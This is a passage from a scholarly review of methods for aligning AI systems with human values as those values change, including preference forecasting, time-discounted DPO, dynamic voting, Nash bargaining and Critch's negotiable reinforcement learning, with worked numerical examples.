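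Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished in 15 minutes or less. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come top. A value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from someone who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The researchers took this as some evidence that the method finds expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance.

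The study gives stronger evidence that people accept the process than that the process finds wiser values. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding partly to the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to bias in the model. Researchers could test for this by writing equally persuasive stories for both directions of each change and seeing whether people still agreed on which value was wiser. All three researchers later worked on Full-Stack Alignment, a programme that covers institutions as well as AI systems.

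### Forecasting survey answers

Survey records offer a more direct test of whether a machine can predict how values will change. Kim and Lee (2023) trained a language model on answers from 68,846 Americans in the General Social Survey, which has run since 1972, and used it to predict answers for years when the survey left a question out. Given one person who held an opinion and one who did not, the model rated the first as more likely to hold it about 86% of the time. However, filling a gap is easier than forecasting, because the model can use answers from both before and after the missing year.

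The working paper *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) tested forecasts on the same survey. Ghenis gave models the percentages up to a certain year and asked them to predict those for a later year. In one test, GPT-3.5 predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions from data ending in 2010. It was wrong by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change since 2010. Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 of the 16 questions, although the paper's table marks two misses. The model usually predicted too little change.

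That test is weaker than its 14-year span suggests, because GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021 and may already have included evidence of how opinion moved for most of the period. Ghenis therefore ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans saying that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the figure would fall between 66% and 72%. The actual figure in the survey was 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure as the forecast would have produced an error about half as large.

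Support for legal abortion for any reason, by contrast, rose from 56% to 60% over the same three years, so a general trend towards liberal views would not have predicted both results. Approval of same-sex relations fell by 10 points among people under 30, which is hard to explain by one generation replacing another. Part of the fall may come from the survey's move from face-to-face interviews towards web questionnaires, or from 2024 being a polarised election year.

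Ghenis argues that a long trend matters more for this purpose than a three-year dip, though he admits nobody knows yet whether the dip is temporary. He may be right, but a forecaster who dismisses every missed reversal as noise can never be proved wrong. The models were also far too overconfident, with 90% ranges that contained the true figure only 40% to 50% of the time.

### When the order of arguments matters

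Even perfect forecasting would leave a problem if reflection can lead the same person to different views. Suppose a resident of the city with the roads and clinics starts out wanting to split the budget equally. She hears one argument for spending 90 of the 100 units on roads and another for spending 30, and each moves her halfway from her current view to its conclusion. If she hears the argument for 90 first, she moves to 70 units for roads and then back to 50. If she hears it second, she moves to 40 and then to 65. The order of the arguments alone changes her final view. Repeating them doesn't settle it, since she ends up alternating between 70 and 50.

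A defender can reply that this is a flaw in her reasoning, and that a better version of her would remember both arguments and weigh them together. That would remove many effects of order, but probably not all. Someone who becomes a monk at twenty and someone who becomes a parent may both reflect carefully for the rest of their lives, and each may come to value things the other never learns to appreciate.

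Yudkowsky replies that a system should act only where the possible paths agree. In both orders the resident wants at least 50 units for roads, so a system could rely on that much and leave the rest for her to decide. But the system can do less as the paths diverge. He also thought different starting designs might settle on different final answers, each best by its own standard, and he accepted this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That seems too relaxed, because the designs might disagree about what counts as good.

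### Choosing what to idealise

Gaining knowledge, experience or wealth can change a person's values in different directions. Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat healthily, might want stricter rules if she knew more about heart disease, and looser ones after living by them for ten years. Ghenis suggests looking at richer people to see what others might value if AI made everyone better off. In 2024, 67% of Americans in the highest-income quarter approved of same-sex relations, compared with 43% in the lowest. He concedes that this doesn't show that income causes the difference. Even if it did, we would still need a reason to treat the opinions of the rich as an improvement.

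Yudkowsky wanted the system to extrapolate people in the way they would wish to be extrapolated. He saw that this could be circular, because we can't ask what a wiser person would mean by "wiser" until we know who counts as wiser. He proposed starting with simpler improvements, such as knowing more and thinking faster, then asking the improved person what wisdom is, and repeating this until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circle, but the answer may still depend on the designer's first step, as Yudkowsky admitted when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

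### Why a forecast is not a justification

Even if we could predict exactly what people will believe in 2200, those beliefs could be wrong. ProgressGym measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, so a society that became steadily crueller would count as progressing. Qiu and colleagues chose this measure to avoid assuming a direction for moral progress. But most people find the abolition of slavery a convincing example of progress because they think slavery was wrong, not just because abolition came later.

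Defenders reasonably reply that present opinion is no more certain to be right. If we distrust what people would think after learning more, we seem to have little reason to trust what they think now. This reply justifies relying on conclusions that people reach because they have learned more, but not on a forecast that also includes the effects of propaganda, fashion and forgetting. To separate those effects from learning, we would need to know why people changed their minds, and a series of survey percentages doesn't contain that information.

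Yudkowsky said the output of his system would have "no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Ghenis wants forecasts to inform democratic debate, and would prohibit using them to override what people explicitly want now without their democratic consent.

Yudkowsky also argued that in ordinary life, if someone has heard their friends' argument and still disagrees, the friends should accept that answer, because people are bad at working out what others would come to want and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He exempted the far more capable system he had in mind, but the rule should apply to a model whose forecasts of public opinion three years ahead are off by 14 points. Such a model could reasonably warn people that they may regret a decision, or favour options that they can reverse later.

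## The case for updating as preferences change

A system that serves people for years can ask them again what they want instead of forecasting it. On this view, the system should aim at what people prefer now, measure their preferences again at intervals, and adapt. This requires no theory of moral progress or claim that the new preferences are better than the old ones. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that values and behaviour keep reshaping each other, so any static objective risks going out of date. For example, as people come to care more about the environment, a system built earlier will give sustainability too little weight.

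In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) argues for updating by imagining that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to work on artificial intelligence had succeeded, given their system the values of their time, and seen it spread as widely as language models have today. We would now find its values repressive, and its continued use would discourage people from moving beyond them. This is lock-in, the entrenchment of present values that makes later change hard. Freedman adds that developers will put off realigning a system if it means collecting a large new dataset and retraining from scratch.

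### The effect of stale data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 old comparisons between answers A and B, and people chose A in 80% of them. The developer collects 100 new comparisons, and people choose A in only 30%. In the pooled data, people chose A in 830 of 1,100 comparisons, or 75.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward minus B's is the logarithm of the odds that people choose A. This gap is +1.12 for the pooled data, but ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, for the new data alone. A system trained on the pooled data would therefore recommend A to people who now prefer B by more than two to one.

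The developer could instead count each old comparison as 0.05 of a new one. The old data then count as 50 comparisons, 40 of them for A, which brings A's total to 70 out of 150, or 46.7%. The system now recommends B, as it would for any weight below 1/15.

Partial weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same precision, is about 220 rather than 1,100. If people's preferences had not changed, the developer would have wasted four fifths of the information. But the estimate of 46.7% is still well above the true 30%. Partial weights make sense when nobody knows how much preferences have changed, because a developer who knew would discard the old data and accept a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points from the 100 new comparisons.

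### Discounting by date

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this kind of weighting into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. They let the reward depend on time as well as on the question and answer, and multiply each comparison's contribution to the training objective by

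γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present time step, t is the step when someone made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from the latest past step has a weight of 1, and one made 58 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.05. If every step supplies the same number of comparisons, the effective sample never exceeds about 39 steps' worth of comparisons, however long the record is.

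The best γ depends on how fast preferences move. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues set γ = 1 − √(B/dT), where B is an upper limit on total drift, d is the number of features, and T is the number of time steps. With 8 features and 100 steps, B = 2 gives γ = 0.95, and B = 8 gives γ = 0.90. They prove an upper bound on the trained model's expected shortfall from the best possible model. For a fixed B, this bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Standard bounds for unchanging preferences need only four times as much. The proof assumes that the developer knows B, which is rarely true in practice.

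The experiments used Llama 2, an open language model, and artificial drift. In one dataset of survey questions about global issues, the preferred answers shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Models trained with discounting predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. In other tests, the labels switched abruptly from one automated judge to another, and the advantage reached 20 points when the switch came late and affected most of the data. With no drift, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO. Writing the date into the prompt, a simpler remedy, made little difference.

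These results show that discounting works when preferences change in the way the researchers programmed, but not how often real preferences change like that. A gradual move from American to German answers looks more like one population replacing another than like people changing their minds, and the method treats the two alike because it uses only dates.

Alice asked for healthy meals in January and fast food in June, and which request to follow is disputed. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their discounting method treats present preferences as the most important, so it would order the fast food. They add that their model stops learning once it is in use, so later users get a model aligned to past preferences.

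### Forgetting only what has changed

Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Discounting feedback by date weakens the evidence about accuracy as well as the evidence about length. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to discount only the outdated part. Their system chooses one response at a time, receives the user's rating of only that response, and tracks how confident it is about different features of responses. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the system becomes less confident about the features involved and tries more alternatives for them, while its confidence about other features stays the same.

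They tested it on 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, again with simulated drift. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old data or drop everything before a certain date. A model that stopped learning altogether scored 0.480, worse than random choice at 0.537.

The system reacts very quickly. Its running average of a user's errors gives 70% of the weight to the latest one, so if the average is 0.1 and the next error is 0.6, the average jumps to 0.45. The forgetting step ran in about 40% of interactions. In many of those, the trigger was probably ordinary inconsistency rather than a change of preference, which is a problem for any method that updates this fast.

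A system can sometimes learn new preferences without forgetting old ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a language model that learned from 1,500 interactions in which three preferences appeared one after another. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones, but the three were compatible. Updating is much harder when satisfying a new preference means giving up an old one.

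### Group decisions that change preferences

A group's decisions can change what its members want. In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (2013), Parkes and Procaccia use the example of MoveOn, an American advocacy organisation with millions of members. Once MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' priorities shift, and its next choice of cause should reflect their new priorities.

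They model this as a Markov decision process. The state is the complete list of members' rankings, the action is the cause the group chooses, and each member has some probability of moving from one ranking to another after each choice. A policy assigns a cause to every possible list of rankings, so it is a voting rule. Designers can therefore require it to satisfy conditions from voting theory, such as Condorcet consistency, which means choosing any option that a majority prefers to each alternative.

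Suppose 55 of a group's 100 members prefer cause A and 45 prefer cause B. Campaigning for A changes nobody's mind, but the first month of campaigning for B wins over 30 of A's supporters. If the group scores each month by how many members favour the chosen cause, two months of A score 110 and two months of B score 45 + 75 = 120. The highest-scoring policy ignores the majority in the first month, which Condorcet consistency forbids. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) discusses cases in which voting conditions prevent the best long-run outcome. But the condition also stops the group from raising its score by changing what members want, which is a risk for any system that causes some of the preference changes it tracks.

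The number of possible states grows very fast. Ten members ranking three causes can produce over 60 million lists of rankings. Parkes and Procaccia reduce this number by grouping members who respond to decisions in the same way into a few types, then tracking only how many members of each type hold each ranking. With a single type, the 60 million lists reduce to 3,003 cases.

Their method takes as given the probabilities that members will change their minds, and keeps the members and options fixed. They argue that this is reasonable for an organisation whose mix of members stays roughly the same. It is less reasonable for the city that extended the vote to its newer residents, because that changed who took part.

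### Fairness over many decisions

Even an up-to-date system can neglect a minority indefinitely if it follows the current majority every time. Researchers who study temporal voting ask what a group is owed over a series of decisions, and *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) allows voters' preferences to change between decisions. In *Online Temporal Voting*, Borodin and Lueger (2026) give the example of friends who choose a restaurant every week. Under simple majority rule, a bare majority with the same tastes could choose the restaurant every time.

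One remedy is proportional justified representation. If a group makes up 30% of voters and its members all approve of a common option in each of ten rounds, at least three of the ten outcomes must each be approved by at least one member of the group. Suppose 70 residents approve only of road projects and 30 only of clinics. Choosing roads ten times produces 700 total approvals, while choosing seven road projects and three clinics produces 490 + 90 = 580. Meeting the requirement therefore reduces total approval by 17% in this example. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies this reduction for several versions of the requirement.

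Repeated voting also gives people more chances to misreport what they want. A resident might withhold approval from a project that is sure to win, so that she looks neglected and gets more influence later. Borodin and Lueger show that several known rules prevent anyone from gaining in the current round by lying. But people might still gain in later rounds by lying now, which matters for a system that keeps asking the same people.

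### A jury of learned preferences

Freedman combines repeated measurement with voting in three stages:

1. The system learns a small set of reward components from comparisons labelled with who made them. It also learns a set of weights for each person, whose own reward function is the weighted sum of the components.
2. When the system has to respond, a language model proposes several answers. A "jury" of these personal reward functions ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
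3. Some time later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The components stay fixed while the system fits weights for the new people and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The third stage requires only a few numbers for each new juror. Freedman cites earlier work in which as few as ten comparisons were enough to estimate someone's weights. The vote can also be inspected, whereas ordinary RLHF combines people's preferences implicitly, through what amounts to a Borda count, a rule that scores options by their place in each ranking.

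Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, because nobody has data from future populations. The six components came from a psychological questionnaire on morality: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the average weights for two groups in each century by hand. The average 16th-century traditionalist had weights of −1.0 for equality and +1.2 for authority, while the average 21st-century progressive had +1.2 for equality and −0.4 for authority. An answer that scores +2 on equality, −1 on authority and 0 on everything else is worth −3.2 to that traditionalist and +2.8 to that progressive.

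The system estimated each juror's weights from simulated comparisons. On a separate set of questions, it ordered pairs of answers as the juror's true weights would 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, under four voting rules. The table gives the number of the answer that won most often, with two numbers where the rules disagreed:

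| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 1 or 9 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 4 or 9 | 3 |

All four voting rules gave the same result in 7 of the 9 cases with a jury from a single century, but in only 1 of 3 with a mixed jury. Freedman suggests that the voting rule matters more when jurors come from diverse groups. That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The 20th-century jurors disagreed with one another almost as much as the mixed jurors did, yet all four rules gave the same result on every question for that jury.

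The mixed jury drew equally from the three centuries and never chose an answer that the 21st-century jury preferred. Adding new jurors is therefore not enough to keep a system up to date if the old ones stay in equal numbers.

### How far behind the jury can fall

Freedman therefore proposes a sliding window, which keeps only the jurors recruited in the last few periods. The calculation of how far this jury can lag behind the population treats each person's priorities as a direction, since doubling all of someone's weights doesn't change how she ranks anything. The distance between two populations is the smallest average distance people's directions would have to move to turn one population into the other. It ranges from 0 to 2, where 2 means everyone in one population has the same priorities and everyone in the other has exactly the opposite ones.

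Suppose the population moves by at most δ in each period, and the window covers ω periods including the present one. Jurors recruited j periods ago then come from a population at most jδ away from today's. The window contains equal numbers from each period, so the average distance is at most

(δ/ω) × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (ω − 1)) = (ω − 1)δ/2

This is the staleness term. With a five-year window and drift of at most 0.04 a year, it is 4 × 0.04/2 = 0.08. That is about how far a population would move if everyone started with the same priorities and 4% of people reversed them completely.

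The full bound also includes error in estimating each juror's weights and sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. A shorter window reduces staleness but leaves fewer jurors. With six components, Freedman expects the sampling error to shrink so slowly that halving it would take more than 32 times as many jurors. A developer could calculate the best window from the rate of drift and a limit on the sampling error, but again, nobody knows the rate of drift.

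The calculation fails when preferences change suddenly. If the population stays still for years and then moves by 0.5 this year, four fifths of the jurors come from a population 0.5 away, and the jury lags by up to 0.4 rather than 0.08. When the city extended the vote, its budget for roads fell from 90 to 65. A five-year average would recommend 85 in the first year and reach 65 only in the fifth. But the city knows when and why its electorate changed, so it could drop the earlier records immediately. An updating system should use such information when it is available, rather than relying on dates alone.

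### Concerns outside the original components

The bound covers only concerns that the original components can express. Suppose people come to care most about protecting wildlife. If two answers score the same on all six of Freedman's components but only one protects wildlife, every juror gives them the same score, whatever their weights. The measured tracking error could be close to zero even though the scores don't reflect whether an answer protects wildlife.

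Recruiting more jurors would not help, because the third stage reuses the original questions, which may never mention wildlife. Freedman's experiment could not reveal this problem, because the simulated people's values consisted entirely of the six components. It tests whether the system can recover known weights, but provides little evidence on whether moral change over five centuries consists of reweighting the same six concerns.

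Defenders can reply that the design is modular, so developers can learn new components when the old ones stop working. If the system predicts new people's choices much less accurately than it predicted earlier people's, the old components may have stopped working. This drop in accuracy will only appear if the questions cover the new concern, so it would help to let new participants write some of them. But learning new components requires another large dataset, which the design was meant to avoid. How much work updating takes will depend on how often components need replacing.

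### Following a change for the worse

Freedman describes the method as "agnostic to the direction of time", which makes it possible to test it on history. It also means that if a society drifted from 21st-century values back to 16th-century ones, the jury would follow at the same speed. A system that tracked American opinion would have followed both the long rise in approval of same-sex relations and the fall between 2021 and 2024.

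One reply is Yudkowsky's warning against letting earlier generations veto later values. The warning applies equally to developers who dislike a change, but it is less convincing when a majority comes to favour taking away a minority's rights, because following the majority then harms people who never agreed to the change.

Another option is to make the system change more slowly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, describes training objectives that combine current preferences with a penalty for moving away from earlier aligned behaviour. In the example of stale data, suppose the system minimises the squared distance from the current 30% plus half the squared distance from the old 80%. It settles on 46.7%, the same result as weighting the old answers at 0.05. The penalty therefore also gives weight to the past, and it slows good and bad changes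 equally. But it gives people time to notice a change and object to it, which is useful if the change comes from a brief panic or a propaganda campaign.

The system could also exclude some options regardless of what people currently prefer. Parkes and Procaccia's framework allows this, since a designer can forbid particular actions in particular states and then find the best policy that avoids them. For example, a city could let its budget follow public opinion but never cut emergency care spending below a set level. This would protect people from some of the worst outcomes, but it gives up part of the updating view, because someone has to choose the limits and decide when they may change. Proportional representation over time protects minorities more flexibly, but a group that gets its way in three decisions out of ten may still suffer badly from the other seven.

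## The case for treating social goals as a bargain

A city may refuse to cut its emergency care budget below a set level because its residents value emergency care, or because nurses once threatened to strike and won that limit in a settlement. On the bargaining view, much of what a society seems to want comes from agreements like the nurses' settlement. Its budgets and laws are terms reached by parties with different interests, and those terms change when new parties join or when someone's alternatives to agreement get better or worse.

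If this is right, a record of collective decisions doesn't reveal the values of a single decision-maker called "the city". A value learner should separately estimate what each party wants and what each would get without a deal. The system's objective will probably need revising when either changes.

### Nash's solution

The standard theory comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who could both gain by cooperating but prefer different terms, and asked what each should expect to get. He assumed they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each has a utility function, which scores outcomes (including gambles) on a scale whose zero point and units are arbitrary. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities they get if they don't cooperate.

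The solution has to meet four conditions, or axioms:

1. The two people never settle on terms if other available terms would be better for both.
2. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
3. Measuring one person's utility in different units does not change the terms.
4. If they would choose certain terms from a large set, they would choose the same terms from a smaller set that still contains them.

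Nash built the third condition into his definition of utility and stated the others as assumptions. Only one rule satisfies all four. It chooses the terms that maximise the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the terms with the largest product give each person 1. If any available terms gave the two people a total above 2, a lottery between those terms and (1, 1) could produce a product above 1, but the largest product is 1. The available terms therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total exceeds 2. In that set, the first two conditions select (1, 1). By the fourth condition, removing the extra terms makes no difference, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original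 problem.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Jack kept the knife, the gains would look more even at 6 and 7, but their product would be only 42. Bill's larger number doesn't mean he did better, because the units are arbitrary. If all of Jack's numbers were doubled, his gain would be 10 instead of 5, and the same trade would still have the highest product.

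The rule may be a prediction as well as a recommendation. *Differentiable Normative Guidance*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that propose divisions, cites later work showing that rational parties who take turns making offers converge on Nash's solution. But the case for the rule depends on its axioms, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution.

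### The city budget as a bargain

In the city that divides 100 units between roads and clinics, suppose that the established residents care only about roads and the newer residents only about clinics. Their utilities are then x and 100 − x. Before the newer residents get the vote, the established residents can pass a budget without them. If talks fail, roads get 80, clinics get nothing, and the city loses the other 20 units to protests and delays. The disagreement point is (80, 0), and Nash's rule maximises

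(x − 80)(100 − x)

The two factors always add up to 20, so their product is largest when each is 10. Roads get 90 and clinics get 10.

Once the newer residents can vote, they can block a budget they dislike. If talks fail now, the city runs on a stopgap budget with 50 for roads and 20 for clinics, and loses the other 30. The rule maximises (x − 50)(80 − x), where x is spending on roads. The two factors add up to 30, so their product is largest when each side gains 15. Roads get 65 and clinics get 35. This budget differs from the earlier one only because the disagreement point has changed, since both sides' interests are the same as before.

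For any disagreement point (d₁, d₂) in this example, spending on roads is

x = (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2

If a new law raised the stopgap funding for clinics from 20 to 30, roads would fall to 60.

The disagreement points are invented, however, and a learner could not infer them from the budgets alone. A 90/10 budget shows only that the two fallbacks differ by 80, so (85, 5) fits as well as (80, 0). Even the original fixed objective, w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(100 − x), can be read as a bargain. Maximising it is the same as maximising x^w × (100 − x)^(1 − w), a version of Nash's product in which both fallbacks are zero and the parties have unequal bargaining power. The learner's estimate of w = 0.9 may therefore reflect how much power road users had rather than how much the city cared about roads.

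To tell these apart, a learner needs evidence from outside the budget record, such as the legal rules for a failed budget or what happened during past strikes. It must also allow for people negotiating less well than Nash assumed. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that people fixate on the first offer and often accept a deal before exploring better ones. On a standard collection of human negotiations, widely used models trained to imitate such data achieved close to zero efficiency. A system that copies past settlements would therefore also copy the negotiators' mistakes.

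### Why the powerful concede a vote

The established residents could have raised spending on clinics to 35 and kept the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, examined the same choice in the nineteenth century, when most Western societies extended the vote and redistribution then increased. They argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, because a promise of future transfers would not have been credible when elites could break it once the threat had passed.

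In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. Each period goes as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether conditions favour a revolution. They do so with probability q.
2. The elite either extends the vote permanently, or keeps power and decides how much to tax and redistribute.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax.

A revolution leaves the elite with nothing but also destroys part of the country's wealth, so the poor would rather have the vote.

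Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor person's income is 10 a year without transfers, 16 with the highest transfers the economy allows, and 14 after a revolution. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady income of 10 is worth 100 today. A revolution is therefore worth 140 and the vote is worth 160. An elite that keeps power can pay 16 this year, but everyone knows it will pay again only in years when the threat returns. Its offer is worth

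16 + 9 × (10 + 6q) = 106 + 54q

If the threat returns one year in ten, the offer is worth about 111, and the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If it returns eight years in ten, the offer is worth about 149, and transfers are enough to prevent a revolt. Transfers become enough when q, the chance that the threat returns in a given year, reaches 0.63.

A more frequent threat makes extending the vote less likely, because the poor can rely on being paid again. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, created a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

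The history is disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the British prime minister Earl Grey, who told Parliament in 1831 that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values within the elite probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. Where that happened, the bargaining model gives the wrong explanation. They also corrected the paper's first proposition in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

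The commitment problem is more general than this dispute. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, uses it to explain why institutions that are bad for society often persist. The problem matters for value learning because transfers made under threat look like generosity in the data. A system trained on a year of unrest would overestimate how much the elite wanted to help the poor, and would wrongly predict that the payments would continue.

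### Harsanyi's fixed weights

Once parties have reached a bargain, a system that serves them has to carry it out, perhaps for years. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests that it could do this with a fixed objective. The theorem concerns Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that no alternative could improve for one principal without making another worse off. If the principals share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises

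w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities and the weights stay the same over time. The principals could bargain over the weights once, and the system would then have the kind of stable objective that cooperative IRL assumes.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) show that this no longer works when the principals have different beliefs. Critch and Russell had in mind countries or companies that might build an AI system together instead of racing to build rival ones. *New paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, adds that cooperation becomes more attractive if each party prefers the joint policy to a simple compromise.

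Their example is a robot that divides a cake between its two owners, a woman and a man. Each owner's utility is 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. She is 90% sure that the cake will be red, he is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour for its own sake. They could tell the robot to give her the whole cake if it is red and him the whole cake if it is green. Each would then expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to the 20 they would get from an even split.

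No fixed weights can produce this policy. With a weight below 1/3 on her utility, the robot gives him the whole cake whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it always splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives her everything. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but even if the robot chooses between them by colour, one owner still expects no more than 20.

### How the weights move

Critch calls the alternative negotiable reinforcement learning. At each step, the system chooses the action that maximises

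w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

P₁(observations) is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs assigned to everything the system has observed so far, given the system's actions. E₁[U₁] is the action's expected utility to her, under her own beliefs updated on those observations. The second principal's terms work the same way. The system therefore judges each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better.

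The formula is recursive because the value of an action depends on what the system will do afterwards. The system works backwards from the last step, choosing the best final action for each possible history, then the best action before that, and so on.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities:

1. The system can choose between whole policies by lottery, so the expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set, one without dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, calculated before the system starts.
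2. Imagine a coin that lands on the first principal's side with probability w₁ and on the second's with probability w₂. It decides which principal's beliefs are true and, at the same time, whose utility counts. Maximising the weighted sum is the same as maximising expected utility in this imaginary world.
3. As observations come in, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each side of the coin. The new probability is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the principal gave to the observations.

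Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and one gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. If it rains, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. A dry second day would make them equal again. If both principals had given rain the same probability, the weights would not have changed, which is Harsanyi's result.

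An observer would see this system gradually come to favour one principal's goals, although neither principal had changed what they wanted. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea in a simple simulated grid. The first principal wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ground was slippery and that each move would fail with probability 0.2.

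In a world where moves always worked, the system at first headed for goal 2. The first principal believed each move was certain to succeed, while the second gave it a probability of 0.8. After eight successes, the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. At the ninth frame the system turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world the first move failed, which the first principal had considered impossible, so her weight dropped to zero and the system went to goal 2.

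Desai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations from each point along the route to estimate how the losing principal would see his prospects. In the world without slipping, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the system turned, then fell sharply. They warn that principals in this position "may be tempted to end cooperation".

The experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the method behaves as the theorem predicts, but little more. It provides no evidence about whether people would accept such a contract. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked for more varied tests, and another pointed out that the system plans from given beliefs rather than learning by trial and error.

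### Accurate predictions and political voice

The weights change according to how well each group predicts events, not how much say it has, so they can fail to follow changes in a society's settlement. If the newer residents get the vote and both groups had thought this equally likely, the weights don't change. If the newer residents turn out to be better at forecasting rainfall, the system shifts towards clinics even though they still can't vote.

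The set of principals is also fixed at signing, so the formula leaves out people who join the city later. A group included with a weight of zero stays at zero however well it predicts, because each update multiplies the old weight.

The weights also don't determine fair terms at the start. Critch points out that completely ignoring one principal can be Pareto optimal, and that the recursion leaves out what each principal could get without a deal. In the city, where utilities are x and 100 − x, any weight above one half on the established residents gives all 100 units to roads. With equal weights, every division of the 100 units ties, including 90/10 and 65/35. Nash's rule can choose one of these budgets, but it must be reapplied when the parties or their fallbacks change.

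A principal who loses an implicit bet has a reason to demand renegotiation. Suppose the cake turns out to be red. The contract he valued at 27 when he signed it now gives him nothing. If he can still stop the robot, so that neither of them gets any cake, they are bargaining again with a disagreement point of (0, 0), and Nash's rule gives them half the cake each. He gains 20 by reopening the contract, and she loses 10.

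If both foresee this when they sign, each expects to get half the cake whatever its colour. That is worth 20 instead of 27, so the advantage of the bet disappears. The nineteenth-century elite had a similar problem, because it could make an attractive promise but could not guarantee that it would keep that promise later.

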